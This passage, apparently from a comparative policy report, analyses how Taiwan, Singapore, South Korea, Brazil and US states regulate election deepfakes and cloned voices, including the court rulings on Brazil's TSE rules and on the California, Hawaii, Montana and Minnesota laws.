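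Prosecutors added a faster way to respond to deepfakes before the local elections of November 2026. On 4 June the Taipei District Prosecutors Office opened a centre for deepfake cases of national importance, staffed by a chief prosecutor and three colleagues, according to Washinmura's *Taipei District Prosecutors Office Establishes National Deepfake Disinformation Processing Center* (2026). Prosecutors can issue a public clarification, ask platforms to remove a clip, or ask the police to stop a website's domain name from resolving, which makes the site hard to reach. The clarification may be the most useful on the last day of a campaign because, like New Hampshire's warning to voters in 2024, it doesn't need a platform's cooperation.

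They can also prosecute whoever spread the fake. The legal study *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), by the Supreme Prosecutors Office (最高檢察署), cites an offence of spreading falsehoods to help or harm a candidate, which explicitly covers audio recordings and carries up to five years in prison.

In July 2026, before the November vote, the lawmaker Hsu Hsin-ying warned that the forensic technology was concentrated in central agencies and that local police could not handle a surge of cases (OECD, *Concerns Over AI Deepfake Detection Capacity Ahead of Taiwan Elections*, 2026). The worry applies most to local elections, in which thousands of little-known candidates stand at once and each has the right to request a test. No figures on the use of the procedure in November appear to have been published, so her warning cannot yet be checked. Abbas and colleagues find that the effect of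 such laws worldwide depends on the capacity of institutions as well as on their powers.

### Singapore's declaration

Singapore chose to rely on the candidate's own word, a quicker kind of evidence. Until 2024, a candidate whose voice had been faked could go to the police, sue under the Protection from Harassment Act or complain to the platform, according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Recourse for political candidates affected by deepfake or fake news* (2024). The returning officer could also order the removal of online election advertising on polling day and the day before, when publishing it is prohibited.

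The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, passed in October 2024, extended that power to the whole campaign. It bans online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, from the formal calling of the election until the polls close, according to the digital ministry's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*. Reed Smith's *Singapore bans deepfakes in elections* (2024) counts audio recordings among the deepfakes covered. The ban also covers dubbing and splicing done without AI, according to Marketing-Interactive, so officials need not prove that software generated a voice. The slowed-down Pelosi video would have been a harder case, since she did say the words.

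The candidate asks the returning officer to review the material and formally declares that it is false. The officer can then order the person who posted it, the platform or an internet provider to remove the material or block it in Singapore. A platform that ignores an order faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore ban on the publication, boosting, sharing and reposting of deepfake content* gives the maximum penalty for anyone else as a S$1,000 fine and 12 months in prison.

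The declaration removes the need to wait for laboratory analysis, because candidates generally know whether they said something. To stop politicians from declaring genuine recordings fake, Singapore penalises lying. Candidates who give false information risk a fine or the loss of their seat, according to South China Morning Post. This should deter lying unusually well, because candidates sign the declaration and could lose the seat they are campaigning for. However, the penalty would come after the vote, and the genuine recording would have been missing during the campaign.

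Singapore's law was first tested in the general election of 3 May 2025. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said afterwards that the country had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes during the nine-day campaign, according to Marketing-Interactive. There are no public reports that the returning officer ordered the removal of a deepfake. One election is not enough to show whether the law deterred people or whether few intended to make deepfakes in a small country with a short campaign and strict rules on online speech.

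Singapore's ban did not cover the clearest known fake of that spring, because the ban protects only candidates. In April a video circulated in which Halimah Yacob, a former president who was not standing for election, seemed to criticise the government. She went to the police. A similar law would not have protected Sule in Maharashtra either.

### The case against a blanket ban

Open Net filed its constitutional complaint against the Korean article on 1 October 2025. The group objects that the ban applies whether a clip is true or false, labelled or not, and whether or not the person in it agreed. It would cover a voter who uses AI to reconstruct a real event that nobody filmed, a satirist who mocks a candidate, and someone afraid of reprisals who speaks through an invented face and voice. Open Net adds that the commission could already act against false deepfakes under the older ban on false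 facts, and that the commission had said so before 2024.

South Korea's ban also covers honest uses of voice cloning, which are often the most valuable to the speaker. In the 90 days before an election, a candidate may not campaign with a cloned voice, even to speak another language or replace a voice lost to illness. Indian parties can do both if they label the result.

Korean officials and legislators have two main replies. The commission argues that a smear can do a candidate irreparable harm, and court cases elsewhere support this. Jang argued in 2023 that any narrower rule would be too vague to apply. His argument is strongest in the last days of a campaign, when officials do not have time to decide whether a clip is misleading or satirical, and whether AI made it is a simpler question.

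Despite the ban, the commission's guidelines allow elected members to use AI material in reports on their work and parties to use it in their ordinary activities, as long as neither amounts to campaigning. Anyone may use it to encourage people to vote. The ban covers only material that is hard to distinguish from reality, so it should not apply to an obvious cartoon. A realistic parody is still illegal even if most of the audience gets the joke, because under the guidelines officials must disregard whether a careful viewer, or one who knows the background, could spot the fake.

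The objectors seem to be right that the ban is too broad, since only 35 of the 8,832 deletions were serious cases. Most of the removals would have been unnecessary under a law limited to deception. It is unknown how many of the 35 the commission would have found under a narrower ban. Some Korean politicians have concluded that it is unrealistic to police everything supporters make. Brazil, which bans campaign deepfakes for the whole campaign, faces the same problem on a larger scale.

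The Singaporean law is narrower, since it leaves out AI material that does not misrepresent a candidate. According to The Edge Singapore, Teo told parliament that the ban applies whether the content is favourable or unfavourable. A speech dubbed into Tamil in a candidate's cloned voice could well count as showing them saying something they never said. Authorised news agencies may show a banned clip to report on it, according to Mothership (2024), but satirists have no such exemption.

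In Taiwan the law lets the person portrayed decide whether to complain, so authorised clones cause no difficulty, but a candidate can still object to satire. In April 2026 the campaign of Lee Sze-chuan, a candidate for mayor of New Taipei, announced that it would sue a cartoonist over a deepfake image (Huang and Wang, 2026, *Lee Sze-chuan Accuses Deepfake Image of Defamation and Plans Legal Action*). A cartoonist who used a cloned voice would run the same risk.

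Korea's Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on Open Net's complaint. The complaint relies on the court's earlier statement that, in political expression, freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception. Opponents of election-window bans in the United States have made a similar argument, but judges there apply a much stronger free-speech guarantee. While the complaint was pending, the Korean commission asked platforms to delete more than 10,000 posts during the 2026 campaign.

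## Brazil, 2023 to 2026: electoral courts and a full ban

In Brazil, a judge usually rules before a post is taken down, whereas South Koreans can wait years for a court to review a post that the election commission has deleted. Brazil has a separate branch of courts for elections, with local electoral judges, a regional court in each state, and the seven justices of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE, from its Portuguese name) at the top. These courts also register candidates and run the voting. According to the record of a hearing in the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, their powers come from the Constitution, the Electoral Code and the general election law.

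The TSE also writes the detailed rules for each election. It must approve them by 5 March of the election year, as MundoCoop explained when the court finished the 2024 rules. The rules must stay within the Constitution and the statutes. Congress had passed no law on AI in campaigns, so the court regulated its use.

During a campaign, the accused has two days to answer a complaint, and the election law then gives the judge 24 hours to decide. Under TSE rules, these deadlines keep running through weekends and holidays from 15 August of an election year. A judge can order a removal before hearing the accused, and can act against unlawful campaign material even if nobody has complained.

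### The mayor's voice in Manaus

Brazil's first well-known voice clone of a politician spread too early for the fast procedure to apply. In December 2023, a recording circulated in which David Almeida, the mayor of Manaus, the largest city in the Amazon, seemed to insult the city's teachers. He had said that same week that the city could not pay their year-end bonus, so many teachers were probably ready to believe the recording.

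Almeida went to the Federal Police on Friday 22 December and called the recording a set-up made with AI, Rede Onda Digital reported. He expected officers to find out quickly who made it. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Targets Manaus Mayor in Election Defamation Case* (2023) collects press reports from the same day that describe an inquiry into electoral defamation. Electoral defamation, like other older offences, covers audio.

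By 9 February 2024, 49 days after the complaint, police had searched suspects' premises and seized equipment in Operation Nirmata, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Used to Defame Manaus Mayor Triggers Federal Investigation* (2024). The exact day the recording first appeared is unclear, but the enforcement lag was probably a few days. No verdict is publicly known, so the time to a final sanction is unknown.

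The municipal election was more than nine months away, but Brazilian police treated the Manaus recording as an election offence from the start. In Britain, a similar gap would have made it hard to treat the Starmer clip as one. Almeida had most of a year to deny the recording, and he won re-election.

### The resolution of February 2024

On 27 February 2024 the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) approved *Resolução nº 23.732*, which banned deepfakes in that year's campaigns. The ban covers synthetic audio, video or both that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate, even with that person's permission. The person may be alive, dead or fictitious. The ban applies to the whole campaign, whereas South Korea's lasts 90 days. It does not cover still pictures, but the labelling duty does.

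This rule would prohibit both uses that Indian parties favoured. A Brazilian party could not use a dead leader's cloned voice to congratulate an old colleague in a campaign video, and a candidate could not use their own cloned voice to dub a speech into another language.

The resolution requires other AI content in campaign material to carry an explicit notice that names the technology, placed at the beginning in audio. Campaigns need no label for logos or for cleaning up the sound of a real recording. They may use disclosed chatbots and avatars, but no chatbot may impersonate the candidate or any other real person. An automated caller that talks with voters in the candidate's cloned voice is therefore illegal in Brazil, while US telephone law allows one if the person who answers has consented.

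Platforms must act against seriously false election content without waiting for a court order. During the election period, they share liability with the poster if they don't immediately remove certain kinds of content, including unlabelled AI material. If someone paid to promote a falsehood, the court can make the platform distribute a correction free of charge to an audience of the same size. Judges may also set a deadline of less than 24 hours for removing false claims about the voting process, such as a clone of an official's voice announcing the wrong polling date.

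A fine under the election law ranges from 5,000 to 30,000 reais, or roughly $1,000 to $5,800. The resolution also classes a deepfake as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose their registration or, if already elected, their office. A court can impose the fine through an ordinary complaint, but removing someone from office requires a separate action with a fuller investigation.

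### What happened in 2024

Brazilians elected mayors and councillors in more than 5,500 municipalities on 6 October 2024, with runoffs three weeks later. The electoral courts do not appear to have published national figures for deepfake complaints, removal times or fines. The best available count comes from Azevedo, who analysed 101 regional court rulings on deepfakes in those elections for a dissertation at the University of Brasília. The count excludes cases that ended with the first judge, so the number of complaints was certainly higher. Azevedo also concluded that deepfakes of women candidates amount to gender-based political violence.

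No one elected in 2024 appears to have lost their seat over a deepfake in a final judgment. The best-documented penalty is a fine in a case from Fortaleza, where Evandro Leitão won the mayoral runoff on 27 October 2024 by less than one percentage point. The complaint against his campaign concerned a social media post with a digitally altered image and voice. The regional court and a TSE justice disagreed about the complaint, and on 8 May 2026, more than 18 months after the runoff, the TSE (2026) unanimously rejected Leitão's appeal. It treated the ban as objective, meaning that using the deepfake is itself the breach, and held that the fine applied.

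That was 558 days after the runoff, more than twice as long as the FCC took to fine Steve Kramer. Brazil's short deadlines apply to the first decision and the removal of content, but appeals over a penalty can continue long after the winner takes office.

Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide from 30 August to 8 October 2024, a period that included the first round of the elections, because the company had refused to suspend accounts and appoint a legal representative. The dispute did not concern deepfakes, but it showed platforms that a judge could carry out a threat against them, which gave them a stronger reason to obey than the fines did.

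### New rules for October 2026

More than 155 million people could vote in the general election of 4 October 2026. The TSE unanimously approved its AI rules for that election on 2 March (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). The main addition in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) is a blackout on new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote such content, even with a label.

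The civil-society researchers Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, suppose that the court had Buenos Aires in mind when it adopted the blackout on AI clips. Hours before the city's 2025 legislative election, an AI video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn. During the blackout, in the last hours of a campaign, judges don't have to decide whether a clip misleads anyone, but they still have to decide whether AI made it.

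Other changes deal with copies and proof:

- Platforms that know of a removal order must also take down identical or nearly identical posts without a new order, and a judge can have other platforms alerted.
- Platforms must give candidates and parties a dedicated way to report violations.
- A judge may reverse the burden of proof where the complainant would find it too hard to show that a recording is fake. The person who published it must then prove that it is lawful, explain how they used AI and show that the information is true.

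The rule on copies addresses a weakness of takedown orders everywhere, since an order against one link does little about a clip that people keep reuploading. But the campaign rules exempt messages that individuals exchange privately or in restricted groups, so a cloned voice can keep circulating in family and neighbourhood groups on WhatsApp after every public copy has been removed. Police can still investigate whoever made the clip. Legal experts quoted by The Rio Times (2026) called private messaging a grey zone and judged the fines too low to deter abuse. They also objected that the rules burden social media companies more than AI developers.

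In August the court made an agreement with ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden message, to create a list of "forbidden voices" of candidates and election officials, according to TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026). Such a list could block a fake before it is made, which no court order can do. But it cannot stop forgers who use free models, and it leaves out people such as journalists and former presidents, whose voices forgers also copy.

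### Jair Bolsonaro's digital endorsement

The most discussed deepfake of the 2026 campaign was a video of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who is serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. It was shown in July at his Liberal Party's convention to nominate his son Flávio for president, and in it the AI-made Bolsonaro urged the audience "to open arms" for Flávio. The left-wing alliance led by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's party asked the TSE for an urgent order, arguing that the video was illegal early campaigning and broke the deepfake ban.

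The party of the prisoner's son had made the message, and few people can have thought that the prisoner had recorded it for the occasion. The case therefore tested whether the ban applied without any deceit, which is the central question in *Brazil's Top Electoral Court Weighs a Bolsonaro Deepfake* (Santos, 2026). Read literally, the 2024 text did apply in such cases. Boselli and colleagues had warned in March that electoral judges were divided between that reading and a narrower one, in which a deepfake must look authentic, and that the new rules had not changed the definition.

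On 11 August the justices were still planning a closed meeting to agree on criteria, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE busca consenso sobre uso de IA e deepfake nas eleições* (2026). They ruled on 1 September, at least 32 days after the convention and 33 days before the vote. Official campaigning had begun on 16 August (O Popular, 2026), so judges around the country had worked through the first 16 days of the campaign without a settled definition. More than 50 pending cases depended on the ruling, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

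Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) chose the narrower reading of the deepfake ban. *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (Meio News, 2026) reports that the court treats AI content as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording and is meant to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statements. The justices also ruled, 5 to 2, that the ban applies only to electoral propaganda. They held, 4 to 3, that streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaigning, and they refused the urgent order by the same margin.

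Accounts differ on why the court did not penalize the video. Savarese (2026), in *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*, reports that the majority considered it material for a private event before the candidacy was official. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, says the court concluded that it was not a deepfake at all. The difference matters to campaigns because the first reason would not protect a party that reused the clip in September.

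The ruling is weaker where it limits the ban to electoral propaganda. The majority could rely on the article's opening words, which refer to electoral propaganda. But the paragraph that bans deepfakes does not repeat those words, and another article of the 2024 resolution extends the ban, where applicable, to political content published outside the campaign period. Under the ruling, a party can play a realistic clone at its convention, stream the event and leave supporters to spread the clip before official campaigning starts.

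After the ruling, the rules for a synthetic voice look roughly like this:

| Use | Position since 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Realistic clone in campaign propaganda, with or without consent | Banned |
| Clone in an obvious cartoon that spreads no falsehood | Allowed with a label, except during the blackout |
| Chatbot that speaks as the candidate | Banned |
| Clone at a party convention | Depends on content, language, audience and context |
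| Noise removal on a real recording | Allowed without a label |

No full count of the voice cases that followed in September and October appears to be public, nor of how quickly judges decided them.

### Judges' power over speech

Critics of the TSE object that it writes the rules, looks for violations, judges them and hears the appeals. The court expanded its powers during the 2022 presidential runoff with a rule that fined platforms for each hour they left up election content it had ordered removed, starting two hours after notice. It also keeps broadening the offences by resolution. In March 2026 the TSE (2026) declared that any unlawful use of AI content is misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, abuse of political and economic power, findings that can end a political career.

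Electoral lawyers writing for the legal publisher Migalhas complain that the rules treat the same technology in different ways. For example, before September a campaign could not easily tell which rule applied to a synthetic narrator, because the labelling article permits AI sound with a notice, while the ban covers the voice of a "fictitious" person.

Boselli and colleagues welcome much of the 2026 resolution, including a duty to tell some users why a platform removed their post and to let them appeal. They worry most about the reversed burden of proof. A politician could use it against a genuine recording, and the publisher might have no way to prove that AI was not involved. The risk is greater for audio because detectors have often labelled genuine Brazilian speeches fake, so a publisher could not rely on them for a defence. The judge must give reasons for reversing the burden, but a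 voice note leaked by an anonymous source will seldom come with evidence of how it was made.

The court's defenders stress timing. *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (Coutinho, 2026) reports that Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques argued in June 2026 for preventing deepfakes before they mislead voters. Justice Dias Toffoli, quoted in TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), calls the blackout "technological silence" and presents it as a way to reduce the risk of deceptive content around the vote. He also defends judges' power to act without a complaint. The Fortaleza case supports their position, because the fine came 558 days after a close runoff, too late to protect voters in that election.

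*Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* (Santano, 2025) notes that Congress had passed no federal law on the subject when the court acted. The court held public hearings in February 2026 and adopted several suggestions from civil society. Unlike some of the Indian officials who can order removals, its judges do not answer to ministers who are running for office.

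The argument from speed justifies quick provisional removals and probably the blackout, which are temporary or reversible. It is a much weaker justification for banning clones that the speaker has approved, or for making publishers prove that a recording is real. The September ruling relaxed the ban on approved clones only for those used outside electoral propaganda and for material that nobody would mistake for a real recording.

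The vote that night did not follow party lines neatly. Of the four justices in the majority, Jair Bolsonaro had appointed Kassio Nunes Marques and André Mendonça to the Supreme Court, and Lula had appointed Toffoli. Azevedo Marques, the advocate of prevention, dissented on every point. TSE justices serve two-year terms, so a different bench may well reconsider the definition before the 2028 municipal elections. The court must issue its rules for those elections by 5 March of that year.

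## US states, 2024 to 2026: deepfake election laws and the courts

By July 2026, 31 US states had passed a law on deepfakes in elections, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Federal judges have mostly dealt with these laws when someone sued to stop one. They have permanently blocked the laws of California and Hawaii, and in September 2026 a judge barred Montana from enforcing its law against one political committee. There is no publicly known fine, conviction or court order under any of the 31 laws against someone who made or spread a cloned voice.

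### What the laws forbid

The number of states with deepfake election laws grew quickly after the New Hampshire robocall. The R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 20 in November 2024. Maryland became the 30th in the spring of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*, published shortly before the Montana ruling, cites the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of 29 laws in effect and two permanently blocked.

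Most of these laws require disclaimers, and most of those with a time limit apply for 90 days before an election. Colorado's law applies from 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. It also requires a notice in the file's metadata that identifies the AI tool and the time of creation. That could help an investigator who had the original file, but a telephone call doesn't transmit the file's metadata.

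A few states ban deceptive deepfakes even if they carry a label. Texas and Minnesota ban them for a set number of days before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. MultiState adds Oregon to this group, while Axios counts every state except Texas, Minnesota and Maryland as a disclosure state. Some other states give people something like a property right in their own voice and appearance. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) gives Montana and Virginia as examples.

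Nearly all the recent laws that have reached the courts cover audio. California's 2024 law applied to "audio or visual media that is intentionally digitally created or modified" if a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. Hawaii's covered "any information, including any video, image, or audio" that was an advertisement, was made with AI or other digital technology, showed someone saying or doing something they had not, and would be believed by a reasonable viewer or listener. Minnesota's ban includes sound recordings. The Texas ban still covers only video, although Wiley lists it among the laws that cover synthetic audio.

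A voice clone also influenced Maryland's law, which forbids knowingly or recklessly using a deepfake to produce materially false election information. In 2024 a synthetic recording imitated the principal of a Pikesville high school. The recording was unrelated to elections, but Biometric Update reports that legislators used it as an example of how much damage a fake could do before anyone checked it.

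### Who can act, and how fast

In most states the candidate whose voice or likeness appears can sue whoever paid for the advertisement and ask a judge to order its removal. Some laws let many more people sue. California's 2024 law allowed anyone who received the material to sue for an injunction, damages and legal costs, even if the defendant had only republished it. Hawaii's law allowed injunction requests from prosecutors, the campaign spending commission, the person depicted, an affected candidate and any organisation representing voters likely to be deceived. Maryland leaves enforcement entirely to the state.

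Penalties range from small fines to prison. Hawaii treated a first offence as a petty misdemeanor, a second within five years as a misdemeanor, and an offence meant to cause violence as a felony.

An injunction is the only one of these remedies that a court might grant before polling day, and how quickly depends on the judge. Lawsuits against the laws give an idea of how long urgent orders take. A federal judge in California ruled 15 days after a satirist sued, and one in Montana ruled 61 days after a committee asked for an injunction. Either ruling would have come far too late in the case of the Slovak recording. An injunction also needs a known defendant, and the laws typically exempt platforms and news organisations, so a candidate may have nobody to sue if an anonymous account posts a clone.

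Maryland has a quicker remedy that doesn't require a defendant, a judge or a platform's cooperation. After a credible report of a deepfake or other false election information, the state administrator of elections must publish the correct information. New Hampshire did the same on its own initiative the day after the Biden robocall.

### California: a cloned voice and two lost laws

California's 2024 election deepfake laws were partly a reaction to a parody that cloned Kamala Harris's voice. In July of that year Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which the cloned voice called Harris a diversity hire. Elon Musk shared it without mentioning that it was a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed several bills on election deepfakes. Kohls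 sued the same day.

The suits that followed in California and other states had reached these positions by late 2026:

| Law | Who sued | Ground of the ruling | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, on people who spread deceptive election content | Kohls, The Babylon Bee and another satirist | Free speech, vagueness | Permanent injunction since 29 August 2025; the state appealed |
| California AB 2655, on platforms | X and Rumble | Section 230 | Permanent injunction for X and Rumble since 20 August 2025 |
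| Hawaii Act 191 | The Babylon Bee and a local satirist | Free speech | Permanent injunction since 30 January 2026 |
| Montana SB 25 | A political committee and its treasurer | Free speech | Temporary injunction for the plaintiffs only since 16 September 2026 |
| Minnesota's deepfake ban | Kohls and a state legislator; X | No ruling on whether the law is constitutional | In force |

AB 2839 banned knowingly spreading deceptive election content with malice from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days after it. Newsom's office described it as a disclosure law no more onerous than others, such as Alabama's, according to Fortune (2024). Kohls's lawyer, Theodore Frank, replied that the governor of Alabama had not threatened his client.

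On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of AB 2839, which he called "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* notes that he left one provision in place. It required a spoken notice in audio-only recordings and was the only enforceable part of AB 2839 for nearly eleven months.

#### Why AB 2839 failed

Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down all of AB 2839 in August 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025). He began with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content, and AB 2839 applied only to speech about candidates, officials and voting. It also treated viewpoints differently, because it punished deepfakes likely to harm a candidate but not those likely to help one. And it was more lenient to some speakers,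 since candidates could post labelled deepfakes of themselves.

A law of this kind has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and cited the Biden robocall among the state's evidence.

The state lost on the second half of the test because Mendez found that less restrictive options were available. He pointed out that people whose reputations suffer can already sue for defamation, breach of privacy or copyright infringement. He also suggested narrower versions of the law. One would cover only false speech that causes interference with voters, coercion or intimidation, another would let only the harmed candidates sue, and a third would cover only false statements about the time, date, place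 or manner of voting.

The two sides' experts disagreed about whether correcting political deepfakes could be an effective alternative to restricting them. California's expert called the deepfakes "sticky" and thought they spread too fast for a government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert replied that X's Community Notes, which let users attach corrections to posts, and its chatbot Grok were already correcting deepfakes on a large scale. Mendez found that the state had not shown such alternatives would fail.

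That finding fits social media better than it fits cloned voices in general, because nobody can attach a note to a robocall or to a recording shared in a private chat. The lawsuits Mendez mentioned are also a weak substitute, because a defamation case rarely ends before the election. His strongest objection was to the law's reach, since letting any recipient sue anyone who shares a clip gives political opponents an easy way to harass each other.

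AB 2839 would be hard to repair by making it even-handed. Singapore's ban applies to both flattering and hostile deepfakes, and South Korea's covers all realistic AI campaign material. A similar rule would remove the viewpoint bias, but it would also restrict more harmless speech and so do worse on the least-restrictive-means test.

#### Satire and compelled labels

California's law exempted satire only if it carried a label, though Wiley attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to the lack of a satire exemption. The label requirement created a second constitutional problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that Mendez found the law both censored and compelled speech.

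Hawaii's law required audio recordings to carry a spoken notice, at the beginning and the end, that the recording had been manipulated by technical means and depicted speech that did not occur. The notice takes about six seconds to read, so the two readings would take up about 12 seconds of a 30-second advertisement. If someone had made the recording from an existing one, the law also required a reference to the original. Read literally, this could require a satirist to list the speeches used to clone a politician's voice.

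Courts are more likely to uphold required labels on paid campaign advertisements than on jokes. The Federal Election Commission and many states already require campaigns to disclose information such as who paid for an advertisement. A separate California law, AB 2355, which Kohls did not challenge, requires political committees to disclose when AI generated or substantially altered an advertisement. The law covers audio and requires only a short notice. It applies whether the advertisement praises or attacks someone, so it avoids the viewpoint bias that Mendez criticised in AB 2839.

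#### AB 2655 and Section 230

California's second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block some deceptive election content (including audio) around election time, label other such content, and give Californians a way to report anything the platforms had missed. X and the video platform Rumble sued, and on 20 August 2025 Mendez barred the state from enforcing the law against them.

Mendez relied on Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws, so he did not rule on the platforms' free speech claims. The order formally protects only X and Rumble, but he also declared that applying AB 2655 to any provider of an interactive computer service would violate federal law.

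This ruling restricts states more than the defeat of AB 2839 does, because a state could rewrite a speech law more narrowly and try again, but it cannot amend Section 230. India, South Korea and Brazil rely on orders or duties that make platforms remove cloned voices quickly. American states cannot impose such duties unless Congress amends Section 230 or a higher court interprets it differently.

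California appealed on 19 September 2025, three weeks after the AB 2839 ruling. No decision appears to have followed, and Axios still listed California's law as permanently blocked a year later. Part of the state's AI Transparency Act has since taken effect. It requires disclosures on AI-generated content and regulates the companies that supply the tools rather than the people who speak about candidates.

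### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191, which lasted a little longer, made it an offence to spread deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. It applied from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election, about nine months in 2026. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about Hawaiian politics, sued in June 2025. O'Brien wanted to publish an AI-made picture of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

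In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Hawaii argued that the Babylon Bee and its co-plaintiff had no right to sue because neither had been prosecuted. It also argued that its election deepfake law did not apply to satire because readers recognise it. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii rejected both arguments. She reasoned that officials had never promised not to enforce the law against the plaintiffs, and that the long list of people who could sue under it made a case against them realistic. Readers had also mistaken some of the Bee's stories for real news, so a court could well decide that a reasonable person would believe one.

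Park then applied strict scrutiny and permanently blocked the law on 30 January 2026, one working day before it was due to apply again. She objected that the law punished risk instead of actual harm, which left decisions to the "value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency" (quoted by Fox News). The legal scholar Clay Calvert, whose work the American Enterprise Institute published, agreed in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) that the law was too broad.

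In the summer of 2026, Hawaii's legislature passed a different law, which bans deepfakes of people in advertisements without their consent. This is closer to a right over one's own voice, which courts know well from commercial advertising. But politicians don't usually consent to parodies of themselves, so the dispute over satire will arise again unless the law exempts it.

The Montana case was the first of these in which officials had started to enforce the law. A committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state's commissioner of political practices. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the commissioner sent the committee a letter about the first complaint on 29 April 2026, nine days after the candidate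 filed it.

The committee and its treasurer, a former legislator, sued a week later. The commissioner then said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge ruled that this did not end the case. On 16 September, 48 days before the midterm elections, the court temporarily blocked enforcement. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclaimers on negative advertisements with AI-generated content, so, like AB 2839, it favored some viewpoints over others.

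The ruling concerned flyers, but its reasoning would apply equally to a cloned voice. It also shows that a disclaimer law can fail in court even when the speaker is a political committee and the state requires only a label.

The injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer. The Montana judge was following *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court told lower courts not to block government policies for people who were not part of the case. Everyone else in Montana still had to obey the law during the campaign, but *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) predicted that voters would see more AI in advertisements in the following weeks.

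### Minnesota: two challenges without an answer

R Street wrote in November 2024 that the outright bans in Texas and Minnesota were legally vulnerable. Two years later both were still in force, although Minnesota's had been challenged in two lawsuits. Minnesota's law forbids spreading an unauthorised deepfake of a candidate with intent to injure the candidate or influence the election, and WashU Law's *Political Media* confirms that labelling the deepfake is not a defence.

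Kohls and the state legislator Mary Franson sued Minnesota over its election deepfake law in the autumn of 2024. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case went on. She found that the ban did not threaten Kohls because it covers only what a reasonable person would believe, and he labelled his videos as parody. She also found that Franson had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. The judge threw out a declaration by the state's expert on misinformation because it cited articles that an AI tool had invented. No final ruling on the law itself is publicly known.

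X sued in 2025 to challenge Minnesota's deepfake law. By September 2026 it had amended its complaint, and the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, was asking the court to dismiss the case, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). The court does not appear to have ruled on his request.

Minnesota's ban has therefore survived so far because of who sued, and the courts have not yet ruled on its content. The Hawaii court accepted a satirist's fear of prosecution on similar facts. The ban is also stricter than the California law in that a speaker cannot avoid liability by adding a label.

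### Is a deceptive voice clone a kind of fraud?

States defending these laws argue that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and that a cloned voice meant to deceive voters is much the same thing. Mendez answered that fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and that it caused actual injury, and AB 2839 required neither. He cited *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that even a deliberate lie can be protected speech. He also rejected the comparison with defamation, because AB 2839 covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, including harm to a candidate's electoral prospects.

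Impersonation is a better comparison for the states. Someone who passes off a voice clone as genuine lies about who is speaking, whatever the words are, and laws against posing as a public official already punish that kind of lie. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, made this point in support of California, but Mendez noted that the group conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

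The comparison with fraud is harder to apply to elections because a bank customer who sends money to a cloned voice can show the transfer, while a voter who stayed home cannot easily prove why. The FCC avoided this problem in Steve Kramer's case by relying on the spoofed number, but that approach is not available under a law about the content of a recording.

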